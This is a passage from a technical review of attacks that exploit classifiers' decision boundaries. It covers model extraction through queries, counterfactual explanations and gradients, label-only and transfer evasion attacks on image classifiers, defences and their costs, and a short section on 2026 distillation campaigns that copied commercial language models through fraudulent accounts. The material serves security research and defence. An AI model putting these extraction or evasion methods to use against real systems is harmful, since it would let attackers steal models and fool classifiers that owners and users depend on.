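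The highest probability is about one half where two classes tie and the others are very unlikely, and about one third where three classes tie. The selection therefore moves the images towards the boundary and then along it, to places where more classes meet.

Biton Dor and Mirsky compared this with several earlier attacks, including Black-Box Ripper and DFME, which both use image generators to create their queries.

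| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Photographs of monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the target | 93.1% | 82.5% | 90.0% |
| Boundary sampling: accuracy | 86.3% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| Boundary sampling: queries | 0.62 million | 0.82 million | 1.41 million |
| Black-Box Ripper: accuracy | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Black-Box Ripper: queries | 410 million | 604 million | 86 million |
| DFME: accuracy | 58.5% | 58% | 61.7% |
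| DFME: queries | 10 million | 10 million | 9.16 million |

They describe the saving as 10-fold to 600-fold, but by the figures in the table it ranges from 6.5-fold (against DFME on the monkey photographs) to 737-fold (against Black-Box Ripper on CIFAR-10).

The researchers attribute the reduction in queries to the evolutionary search, which changes the images directly and doesn't need an image generator. Querying near the boundary wasn't the cause, because the attack used exactly as many queries when they reversed the selection to keep the images the target classified with the most confidence. Sampling near the boundary did make the surrogates more accurate, by 12 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, 1 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on the monkey photographs.

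The attack also needs the target's probabilities to select images, so it doesn't work in this form on a service that returns only hard labels. Finding 820,000 boundary points from labels, at 20 queries each, would take about 16 million queries. Wang and Luan list other attacks that find inputs near the boundary using only hard labels.

Biton Dor and Mirsky acknowledge that owners may be able to detect the attack, since ordinary customers rarely send many inputs that the classifier is unsure about. A published boundary would give the attacker these inputs without any queries. The researchers didn't report how often the surrogate and the target gave the same label, so their results don't show how faithful the copies are.

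### What real data changes

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that a target's answers reveal little about its boundary once the attacker has some real data. On this view, the target only supplies labels, which people could supply instead.

Researchers gave attackers part of the target's training data without the labels. They then trained surrogates on that data using the target's probabilities, its hard labels, or the correct labels from the original dataset. All three kinds of surrogate were about equally accurate, both on CIFAR-10 photographs and on a language task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

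The amount of real data mattered much more. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, a surrogate was right on 79.2% of test pictures, and with 50% it was right on 92.1%, compared with 95.5% for the target. Adding queries from other sources improved accuracy by up to 50% for attackers with 1% of the data, but by at most 1.4% for those with 50%.

These findings are consistent with Biton Dor and Mirsky's because only some of the attackers start with real data. An attacker without any doesn't know which parts of the boundary matter. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has about a one in ten million chance of resembling the data a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained to handle. Most of that classifier's boundary therefore runs between images that no customer would send. An attacker with real photographs can ignore that part of the boundary and train the surrogate on the inputs that matter.

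An experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues falls between the two. Their attacker had no real photographs but used an image generator to make realistic pictures of the right kinds of object. They then added pictures altered to lie near the surrogate's boundary, and asked the target for hard labels. This improved fidelity in only 6 of 15 comparisons, and the changes ranged from a loss of 3.8 percentage points to a gain of 3.0. Querying near the boundary seems to help much less when the attacker already knows roughly what real inputs look like.

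That knowledge can also replace many queries. With 10,000 generated pictures chosen by uncertainty, one of Oliynyk and colleagues' surrogates classified 78.5% of real CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Biton Dor and Mirsky's surrogate classified 74.6% correctly after 820,000 queries. The comparison is rough because Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a more accurate target and started with a surrogate already trained on other photographs. For reasons like these, *SoK* advises against ranking attacks from different papers.

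Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy but not fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues measured both in an attack on an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They recorded the classifier's probabilities for each of 1.3 million public pictures. They counted a surrogate's answer as accurate if the correct class was among its five most likely, and also measured fidelity on the top five classes.

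| Pictures used | Labels | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Correct labels | 83.5% | 85.0% |
| 10% | Target's probabilities | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| 100% | Correct labels | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| 100% | Target's probabilities | 94.3% | 96.2% |

The target's answers therefore contain some information about its own boundary, but in this experiment they gave the copy only 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points more fidelity than correct labels did.

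Real data is useful even without labels. Jagielski and colleagues used the target to label only 250 CIFAR-10 pictures, and trained their copy with a method that also learns from unlabelled ones. The copy's fidelity to the target was 88.8% with the rest of the training pictures available, compared with 53.6% with the 250 labelled pictures alone.

Whether an attack saves money depends on the price of a query. Shafran and colleagues estimate that paying people to label the CIFAR-10 dataset would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that uses 20 million queries is cheaper than that only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Boundary sampling uses 820,000 queries, so it would be cheaper at any price below about $0.003 per query. If the owner published the boundary, the labels would be free, but the attacker would still need suitable data and computing power to train a surrogate.

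### Changing the size of the target and the surrogate

Oliynyk and colleagues also tested whether larger models are harder to copy. They trained three targets on CIFAR-10. One was SimpleNet, with about 5 million parameters. The other two were ResNet-34 networks with about 21 million each, one trained from scratch and the other already trained on a large photograph collection called ImageNet. They attacked each target with three kinds of surrogate, using only hard labels. With 45,000 queries, fidelity was as follows:

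| Surrogate | SimpleNet target | ResNet-34 target, from scratch | ResNet-34 target, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 90.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 92.0% | 93.5% | 96.8% |

All three surrogates matched the ResNet-34 trained from scratch slightly better than they matched SimpleNet, even though the ResNet-34 has four times as many parameters. This is probably because the ResNet-34 was more accurate, at 93.6% against 91.8%. The pre-trained ResNet-34 was the same size but 97.1% accurate, and the two ResNet surrogates matched it even better.

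Replacing a ResNet-34 surrogate with the shallower ResNet-18 lowered fidelity by at most 1.4 percentage points, and with only 1,000 queries it raised fidelity by 0.9 to 3.8 points. The SimpleNet surrogate did worse, but its size may not be the reason, because it was the only surrogate that started from random weights. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate to suit the amount and complexity of the attacker's data, not the size of the target.

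The attacker's data had a larger effect than either model's size. When ResNet-18 copied the pre-trained target with 45,000 queries, its fidelity was 95.4% with the original training pictures, 91.8% with other real pictures of the same kinds of object, and 74.0% with generated pictures.

These results cover only a fourfold range of target sizes and a single task. Biton Dor and Mirsky tested more varied target designs, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a million queries per target. The surrogate was 20 percentage points less accurate than LeNet, a small early image network, and 16 points less accurate than DenseNet, a much deeper one, so here too the larger model wasn't harder to copy.

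Other researchers have used surrogates smaller than their targets. *DiMEx* (2026) pairs a ResNet-34 target with a ResNet-18 surrogate to represent an attacker with limited computing power. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025) covers large models that analyse networks of linked items. Its compact surrogates often matched the target's accuracy with far fewer parameters, but a surrogate of a different design, called GPS, had higher fidelity. A small surrogate may therefore be good enough for a thief who wants the target's accuracy, but not for someone who needs to reproduce its mistakes.

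The difference in size can be much greater for models that generate text or images. In *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the outputs of one with 397 billion, and an image generator with 31 million parameters on the outputs of one with 777 million. They used these pairs to test a defence, so their experiments don't show how small a copy can be before it loses a particular ability.

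### Copying commercial language models

In 2026, AI companies reported that competitors were copying their commercial models on a large scale by training on the models' outputs, which is called distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a limit on each account might not have stopped them. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named those companies and three others in a joint advisory on distillation. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, one operation by Alibaba involved 151 million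 exchanges. Also in September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated their conversations with the models and did not break into OpenAI's systems. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. All these models generate text, so each answer gives a copier far more to train on than a classifier's single label does. The campaigns copied the models' behaviour, and none of these reports describes anyone recovering weights or a decision boundary.

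## Explanations that reveal points on the boundary

Organisations rarely publish a whole decision boundary, so outsiders probably learn pieces of it most often from counterfactual explanations, which might tell a refused applicant what income would have been enough. Each explanation gives an attacker a point on the boundary that would otherwise take about 20 label queries to find. If that point is the closest one to the applicant, it also shows the boundary's orientation there.

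### How many explanations give away a linear rule

The linear classifier in the earlier example accepts an applicant when 2x₁ − x₂ is above 1, so it refuses one at (0, 0). The closest boundary point to that applicant, in straight-line distance, is (0.4, −0.2). The shortest route to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the weights must be in the ratio 0.4 to −0.2, or 2 to −1. Putting the point into 2x₁ − x₂ gives the threshold of 1, and the refusal shows which side of the line is refused. An attacker who sees only labels needs about 40 queries to find this line and about 600 to find a linear rule with 30 features, whereas one explanation that gives the closest boundary point is enough in either case.

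That result depends on how the lender measures "closest". Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, worked out how many answers an attacker needs to recover a linear boundary over p features:

| Type of explanation | Straight-line distance | Sum of the changes, or largest single change |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual on the boundary | 1 explanation | p + 1 explanations |
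| Robust counterfactual, set back from the boundary | 1 explanation and 1 label | p + 1 explanations and p + 1 labels |

If the lender measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the features, there is always a closest point that changes only one of them. For the applicant at (0, 0), it is (0.5, 0), because changing x₁ has twice the effect of changing x₂. The attacker learns that x₁ has the larger weight and that the boundary passes through (0.5, 0), but many lines fit both facts. The explanation for an applicant at (0, 1) is (1, 1). Only one line passes through (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), so two explanations are enough here, one fewer than the bound.

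The attacker has to choose the applicants carefully, because (0, 0) and (0.2, 0) would both get the same explanation, (0.5, 0). Otto and colleagues' method uses one explanation to find the direction in which the lender moves applicants, then picks p more applicants whose explanations will be at different points on the boundary. With 30 features, that makes 31 explanations, far fewer than 600 label queries.

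A counterfactual exactly on the boundary is fragile, because a small error in the applicant's data could reverse the decision. A lender may therefore offer a robust counterfactual, which stays on the accepted side even if the features change slightly. With a margin of about 0.22, the applicant at (0, 0) would get (0.6, −0.3) instead of (0.4, −0.2). Both points lie in the same direction from the applicant, so an attacker who knows the margin can move back by that distance to find the boundary. The attacker needs the applicant's label to know which way to move, so Otto and colleagues count an extra label for each explanation.

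This gives a lender little protection in practice. A lender that explains only refusals reveals the label with every explanation. Keeping the margin secret wouldn't help much either when the lender uses straight-line distance, because the attacker already knows the direction and could locate the boundary with about 20 label queries between (0, 0) and (0.6, −0.3).

The bounds assume that every explanation is exactly the closest point and that every feature can take any value. In practice, software often returns a nearby point instead, applicants can't change their age, and some features are categories. Otto and colleagues leave these cases to future work.

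Otto and colleagues also considered attackers who can't choose their queries, such as a group of applicants who pool the answers they received. If a linear rule accepts (2, 0) and refuses (0, 0), it must also refuse (−2, 0), because a straight line can cross a flat boundary only once. A closest counterfactual reveals more, because the lender must refuse everyone who is nearer to the original applicant than the counterfactual is. For ordinary counterfactuals, Otto and colleagues give an efficient way to check whether a set of answers already determines the outcome for a new applicant.

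### Curved boundaries and networks

The right angle is also useful when the boundary is curved. Dissanayake and Dutta proved in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (NeurIPS 2024) that the line from an applicant to the closest counterfactual is perpendicular to any smooth boundary. Each explanation therefore gives the attacker a tangent, the flat surface that just touches the boundary at the counterfactual.

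Suppose the accepted region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it. The whole region then lies on one side of every tangent, so the attacker can use the shape that the tangents enclose as a copy. If the region is a circle, four evenly spaced tangents form a square with 27% more area than the circle. Eight tangents reduce the excess to 5.5%, and sixteen reduce it to 1.3%.

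In general, Dissanayake and Dutta showed that the expected error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of explanations and d the number of features. With two features, doubling the number of explanations cuts the error to about a quarter, as in the circle. With more features, the error shrinks much more slowly. By this formula, halving it takes 32 times as many explanations with 11 features and 1,024 times as many with 21. Publishing the boundary would spare the attacker from collecting these explanations, so publication matters far more for a curved boundary over many features than for a linear one.

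The error fell faster than the formula predicts when Dissanayake and Dutta tested spherical boundaries, so the formula may be too pessimistic. But it also assumes that the accepted region is convex, which few trained networks guarantee.

The boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so one closest counterfactual inside each piece is enough to recover the boundary. In the weight-recovery attack on a network with 3,072 inputs, finding the equation of one piece from labels takes about 61,000 queries. A single query that returns an exact closest counterfactual gives the same equation, provided the counterfactual isn't at a bend in the boundary.

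The harder part is getting an explanation from every piece. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each one. If the attacker submits n random inputs, the probability of recovering the boundary is at least

1 − k(1 − v)ⁿ

where k is the number of cells the boundary passes through. For each of these cells, some share of all inputs have their closest counterfactual there, and v is the smallest such share. If k is 100 and v is one in a thousand, about 9,200 queries give a 99% chance of success. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that they can't give exact values of k and v, so the formula doesn't predict the cost of copying any particular network.

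### Training a copy on counterfactuals

An attacker can also use counterfactuals to train a surrogate. The simplest method adds each one to the training data as an ordinary accepted applicant, but this puts the surrogate's boundary in the wrong place.

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 0.5 or more and explains only refusals. Applicants with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all receive the counterfactual 0.5. Training tends to leave a gap between the boundary and the nearest examples on each side, so the threshold of a copy trained on these points ends up near 0.4, halfway between 0.3 and 0.5. The copy would then accept an applicant with a score of 0.45, whom the lender would refuse.

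An earlier attack, DualCF, corrects this by submitting each counterfactual as a new applicant and asking for a second counterfactual, which lies just on the refused side of the boundary. The attack doesn't work if the lender never explains acceptances.

Dissanayake and Dutta changed the loss instead. With the ordinary loss, −ln p, a counterfactual to which the surrogate gives an acceptance probability p of 0.5 still has a loss of 0.69. Training therefore keeps raising p, which pushes the boundary back towards the refused applicants. In the new method, called counterfactual clamping, a counterfactual's loss is

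−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p) − ln 2

when p is at most 0.5, and zero otherwise. The loss is 0.09 at p = 0.3 and falls to zero at p = 0.5, where the pushing stops. Refused applicants keep the ordinary loss and push the boundary towards the counterfactuals. There is no penalty above 0.5 because many real counterfactuals lie some way past the boundary. Simply training the surrogate to output 0.5 for every counterfactual worked poorly.

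The researchers tested both methods on small networks with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons. After 400 queries, average fidelity was as follows:

| Dataset | Real data: ordinary loss | Real data: clamping | Random inputs: ordinary loss | Random inputs: clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| COMPAS (criminal justice) | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| DCCC (credit-card default) | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
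| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

In these tests, the attacker knew the network's architecture. When the surrogate had an extra hidden layer, clamping still reached 94% to 97% on real data.

Clamping is less reliable when the counterfactuals are far from the boundary, as they can be with C-CHVAE, a generator whose counterfactuals resemble real applicants. After 200 queries to a service using C-CHVAE on HELOC, surrogates matched the service on 78% of random inputs with clamping and 85% with the ordinary loss. This is probably because the refused applicants push the surrogate's boundary past the true one until it is close to the counterfactuals.

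### Exact copies of trees and forests

An attacker who wants an exact copy of a decision tree can use the method described earlier, which keeps cutting the input space into boxes until none contains a counterfactual. Khouna and colleagues also used it on random forests trained on COMPAS, with these average results:

| Trees in the forest | Nodes | Queries for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
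| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Across the forests tested, the number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power of 0.38, so doubling the nodes increased the queries by about 30%. Surrogates trained on 3,000 queries agreed with the same forests on 98% to 100% of inputs, but training them did not prove that a copy was exact.

These counts are low partly because this version of COMPAS has only five features, three of which are yes-or-no. In the worst case, the researchers' formula gives up to 322,101 queries for a tree with ten thresholds on each of five features, while an attacker who already knew the tree might be able to confirm it with 101. They proved that no attack that divides the space in this way can improve on that worst-case ratio.

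The attack also needs an unusual service, one that finds the closest counterfactual within any box the attacker chooses and explains acceptances as well as refusals. A lender that sends each refused applicant one suggestion doesn't offer this.

Khouna and colleagues' surrogates usually had higher fidelity when trained on approximate counterfactuals than on exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. An attacker benefits from exactness only if the attack uses the fact that no closer counterfactual exists, as the box-cutting attack does.

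### Gradients and other explanations

Some explanations show how strongly each feature affected the decision instead of suggesting a change. For images, these are often saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most. The most basic version is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes as each input changes.

For a linear score, the gradient is the list of weights. For a logistic regression, it is the weights multiplied by p(1 − p). If the example classifier reports probabilities, it gives the applicant at (0, 0) a probability of 0.269 and a gradient of (0.393, −0.197). Dividing the gradient by 0.269 × 0.731 gives the weights, 2 and −1, and the probability gives the constant, so one answer reveals the whole model, including the scale of its scores.

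*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The gradient is constant within each cell and changes when a neuron switches. In the earlier two-input network, f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂) − 1, the gradient is (0, 1) at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) at (1, 1). The difference, (1, 0), is the weight vector of the neuron that switched between them. An attacker who has only labels doesn't have the gradients to subtract.

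The difference doesn't determine the neuron's sign, so Milli and colleagues find the signs by solving linear equations based on the network's outputs. For h hidden neurons, the attack needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of inputs. If the network has d inputs, an attacker who sees only the outputs needs roughly d times as many queries. The proof covers networks that have no biases and whose hidden weight vectors are linearly independent.

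Gradients can also reveal neurons that do not affect the boundary. For example, the extra ReLU(x₁ − 10) considered earlier for this network changes the gradient wherever x₁ is above 10.

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained surrogates to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions. The September 2026 review *SoK* highlights their result for a convolutional network trained on MNIST, where a surrogate reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain thousands of numbers. The advantage was smaller for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10, where gradients reduced the queries needed for 75% accuracy about tenfold.

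Gradients helped attackers even more when they had no real pictures. When Milli and colleagues queried the MNIST network with random noise, 10 gradients produced a surrogate with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 predictions produced one with 71%. All these figures measure accuracy, not fidelity.

Attacks without real data can still require many queries on larger networks. *SoK* cites one, MEGEX, which needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to reach 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A similar attack without gradients needed 20 million.

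Explanations can also help an attacker decide what to query next. LIME, an explanation tool, fits a simple model to a classifier's answers around one input, then reports which features mattered and roughly where their thresholds are. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, used these reports to change inputs one feature at a time, queried the altered inputs, and trained a surrogate on the answers. Their attack needed up to 60 times fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' attack for comparable accuracy and similarity. *SoK*, by the same three researchers, notes that pixel-level explanations of images were not informative enough for this attack.

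### Defences and their cost to the recipient

The least disruptive defences have done little to prevent extraction. SmoothGrad produces a cleaner saliency map by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an input, but Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between attacks that used these averages and attacks that used raw gradients. *SoK* also describes a test in which researchers deliberately distorted image explanations. This made the explanations less accurate for recipients but changed the accuracy of the attacker's surrogate by only 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and 0.65 on CIFAR-10.

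Setting counterfactuals back from the boundary has a more direct cost. In the linear example, moving the suggestion from (0.4, −0.2) to (0.6, −0.3) asks the applicant to change 50% more than necessary, although the applicant also gets a safety margin. Dissanayake and Dutta measured the benefit to the owner on HELOC, using clamping and real test data:

| Type of counterfactual | Fidelity after 100 queries | Fidelity after 200 queries |
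|---|---|---|
| Closest | 95% | 96% |
| Robust | 92% | 95% |
| Resembling real applicants (C-CHVAE) | 80% | 82% |

The robust counterfactuals held the attacker back by only one percentage point after 200 queries. C-CHVAE protected the model much better, but its suggestions are often well inside the accepted region, so applicants may have to do far more than the lender requires.

Another defence uses differential privacy, which adds enough randomness to limit how much an output can reveal about any one record. *SoK* reports that when researchers built this into a counterfactual generator, surrogates did little better than they would have without counterfactuals. The suggestions lost some of their value to applicants. Training the classifier with differential privacy protects the training records but doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. It can also move the boundary and make the suggested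 changes less practical.

An owner can also give each applicant one suggestion instead of several. This makes the model harder to copy, but an applicant who can't follow the suggestion has no alternative. Limits on the number of queries can slow an attack like AUTOLYCUS. They are less useful when an attacker needs only a few dozen explanations, because the requests can look like normal use and the attacker can spread them over several accounts.

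Withdrawing all explanations removes only part of the risk, because attackers can estimate their own from the classifier's predictions. *SoK* cites an attack on image classifiers that kept part of its advantage this way.

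## Fooling a classifier and identifying its training data from the boundary

An attacker can exploit a classifier's boundary without copying the classifier. Changing an input to get a wrong answer is called an evasion attack. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed only one message on the non-spam side of a linear boundary. Image classifiers have curved boundaries, but a change too small for people to notice is often enough to move an image across one. The distance from a picture or record to the boundary can also suggest whether it was in the training data.

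### Finding a nearby misclassified picture from labels

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first label-only evasion attack that worked well on large image networks. To get a classifier to mislabel a picture of a cat, the attacker starts with an image of random pixels that the classifier doesn't call a cat. They make a small random change that keeps the image the same distance from the cat picture, then take a small step towards the cat picture. If the label is still wrong, they keep the new image; otherwise, they go back and try another change. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary until it looks like the original picture but still gets the wrong label.

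The attack adjusts the length of its sideways steps according to how many stay on the wrong side of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, about half should. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature.

On ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the Boundary Attack produced altered pictures about as close to the originals as those from white-box attacks. It averaged 1.2 million queries per picture, while the white-box attack DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. Most of the Boundary Attack's queries made only tiny improvements, and far fewer were enough for a change that people would hardly see. Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, which recognised brands and celebrities, using only the names that the service returned. Most of the altered pictures were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, though some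 had visible noise.

The Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failed steps as well, because they help show which way the boundary faces. Each round of their attack, HopSkipJump, has three stages:

1. Search between the current image and the original to find a point on the boundary.
2. Test many tiny random steps from that point. Average the steps that give a wrong label with the reverse of those that don't. The result points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified region.
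3. Move in that direction, with a shorter step if the first one fails, and begin the next round.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, the original is at (0, 0), and the classifier mislabels any picture for which x₁ + 2x₂ is above 5. The attacker starts on the boundary at (5, 0). From there, tiny steps to the right and upwards give the wrong label, while steps to the left and downwards don't. The average of the steps that give the wrong label points in the direction (1, 1). The true perpendicular to the boundary is (1, 2), so the estimate is 18 degrees off. The attacker moves to (8, 3), searches back towards (0, 0), and meets the boundary at about (2.9, 1.1). The distance to the original has fallen from 5 to 3.1 in one round. The closest point on the boundary, (1, 2), is 2.2 away.

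The table gives the median straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1:

| Target and attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

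With 5,000 queries on ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a distance of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255. Targeted attacks, which make a classifier give one particular wrong label, are harder. HopSkipJump's median distance for targeted attacks on ImageNet was still 38.79 after the same number of queries.

### How many queries newer attacks need

For a large picture, the estimated direction is very rough. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculated how rough. If an attacker tests q random directions at right angles to one another, in a picture with d pixel values, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages

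(1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / d

A colour picture of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. With 200 test directions, the formula gives about 0.0005, which corresponds to an angle of almost 89 degrees. A direction that gave no help would be at 90 degrees, so each round makes only a little progress.

Newer attacks need fewer queries because they reuse information from earlier rounds or consider only smooth changes to the picture. Using both techniques, Xu and colleagues reached an average distance of 3.92 after 10,000 queries to Inception-v4, an image network, compared with 11.65 for HopSkipJump. On an image transformer, the distances were 3.99 and 10.64. Evasion attacks therefore work on transformers too, unlike the weight-recovery attacks described earlier.

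*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes every pixel value by the same amount, some up and some down, and looks for the pattern that crosses the boundary with the smallest change. With the change to each value limited to 3% of the brightness range, it fooled an ImageNet classifier on 67.6% of pictures within 1,000 queries and 93.9% within 5,000, compared with 12.6% and 19.2% for HopSkipJump. RayS, a method from 2020, did almost exactly as well as GuidedRay on this task.

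GuidedRay did improve targeted attacks, because it uses a real picture of the desired class to suggest which values to raise and which to lower. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 81.0% of pictures within 5,000 queries, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier method tested. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 40.2% with one example picture and 77.4% with thirty. However, the targeted ImageNet tests allowed changes of up to 20% of the brightness range, and people would notice a change that large.

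The most effective defence in these tests was adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on altered pictures as well as ordinary ones. It tends to move the boundary further from real pictures. It reduced GuidedRay's success rate in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 81.0% to 5.7%.

Query limits are less of an obstacle than they used to be. When Chen and colleagues published HopSkipJump in 2019, Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would take 11 hours, but 5,000 queries would take less than three minutes. At Amazon's 2016 price, those 5,000 queries would cost 50 cents. Owners can also monitor for long runs of similar queries, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that this monitoring is unreliable.

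### Searching a published boundary offline

Someone with a published boundary can run any of these attacks offline, so the owner sees only the final altered input.

A published boundary also makes the search more efficient. For a linear classifier, the attacker can calculate the nearest misclassified point directly. For a ReLU network, the attacker can get the exact perpendicular from each flat piece of the boundary, while HopSkipJump has to estimate it from hundreds of labels. The search can still end at a point that isn't the nearest. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one picture, it ended in one of two places, at similar distances from the original. Without a query limit, an attacker can start from many more places and keep the nearest point found.

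However, publication doesn't move the boundary closer to real inputs. If a classifier correctly labels every picture within the permitted change, no attacker can fool it within that limit, even with the full boundary. The 5.7% success rate against adversarial training doesn't mean the other 94.3% of pictures were safe within that limit, because a search limited to 5,000 labels can miss misclassified points. An attacker with the boundary could search much more thoroughly, and so could an outside researcher checking the owner's robustness claims.

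The nearest point on the boundary is also not always useful to an attacker. Almost any small change to a picture produces another valid picture, but a change to the features of a malicious program may describe a program that doesn't run. A fraudster can choose the amount of a transaction but not the age of the stolen account. Someone attacking a malware or tabular classifier therefore has to look for the nearest point they can produce. A published boundary would let them check each candidate without submitting it to the classifier.

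### Transfer attacks

An attacker who doesn't have the boundary can still use a transfer attack. They train or download a surrogate model for the same task, use its weights offline to find a small change to an input that fools the surrogate, and then try the altered input on the target. This takes only one query to the target, so query limits don't prevent it. The attack can work because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes on altered inputs.

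Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, using 18 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. Some of the models were defended, meaning their developers had tried to make them resist altered inputs, for example by adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. The table shows the average share of images the targets misclassified. In each case, the defended surrogate was the one with median robustness.

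| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.6% |

Attackers did best when the surrogate matched the target. Earlier evaluations had used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate with an undefended surrogate and 17.2 with a defended one. Defended models were still much harder to fool than undefended ones.

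Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a more robust surrogate produces better attacks on defended models, and concluded that the surrogate's robustness was not a significant factor. Across ten surrogates, the correlations for the nine attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5. Ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect for a particular attack.

Attackers can also combine a surrogate with queries to the target. They use the surrogate to choose a direction in which to change the input, and the target's labels to estimate how useful that direction is. Xu and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can be used as a classifier. Within 10,000 queries, their attack fooled CLIP on 30.7% of pictures without a surrogate and on 78.8% with two surrogates.

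### Disclosing whether a model is defended

If attackers do better when their surrogate matches the model, an owner might gain by not saying whether the model is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to estimate how much. In their game, the owner chooses a defended or undefended model, and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. They compared a version in which both choose at the same time with one in which the attacker learns the owner's choice before choosing.

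For VNI-FGSM, one of the strongest attacks, the target's error rates on ImageNet were:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

An owner who discloses the choice should use the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. An owner who keeps the choice secret can lower the error rate to 36.07%, whichever surrogate the attacker uses, by picking at random with a 21.53% chance of using the undefended model. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, disclosure does not raise the error rate under this attack, because the owner should always use the defended model.

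Disclosure made the owner worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure left the owner no worse off on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 percentage points worse off on ImageNet.

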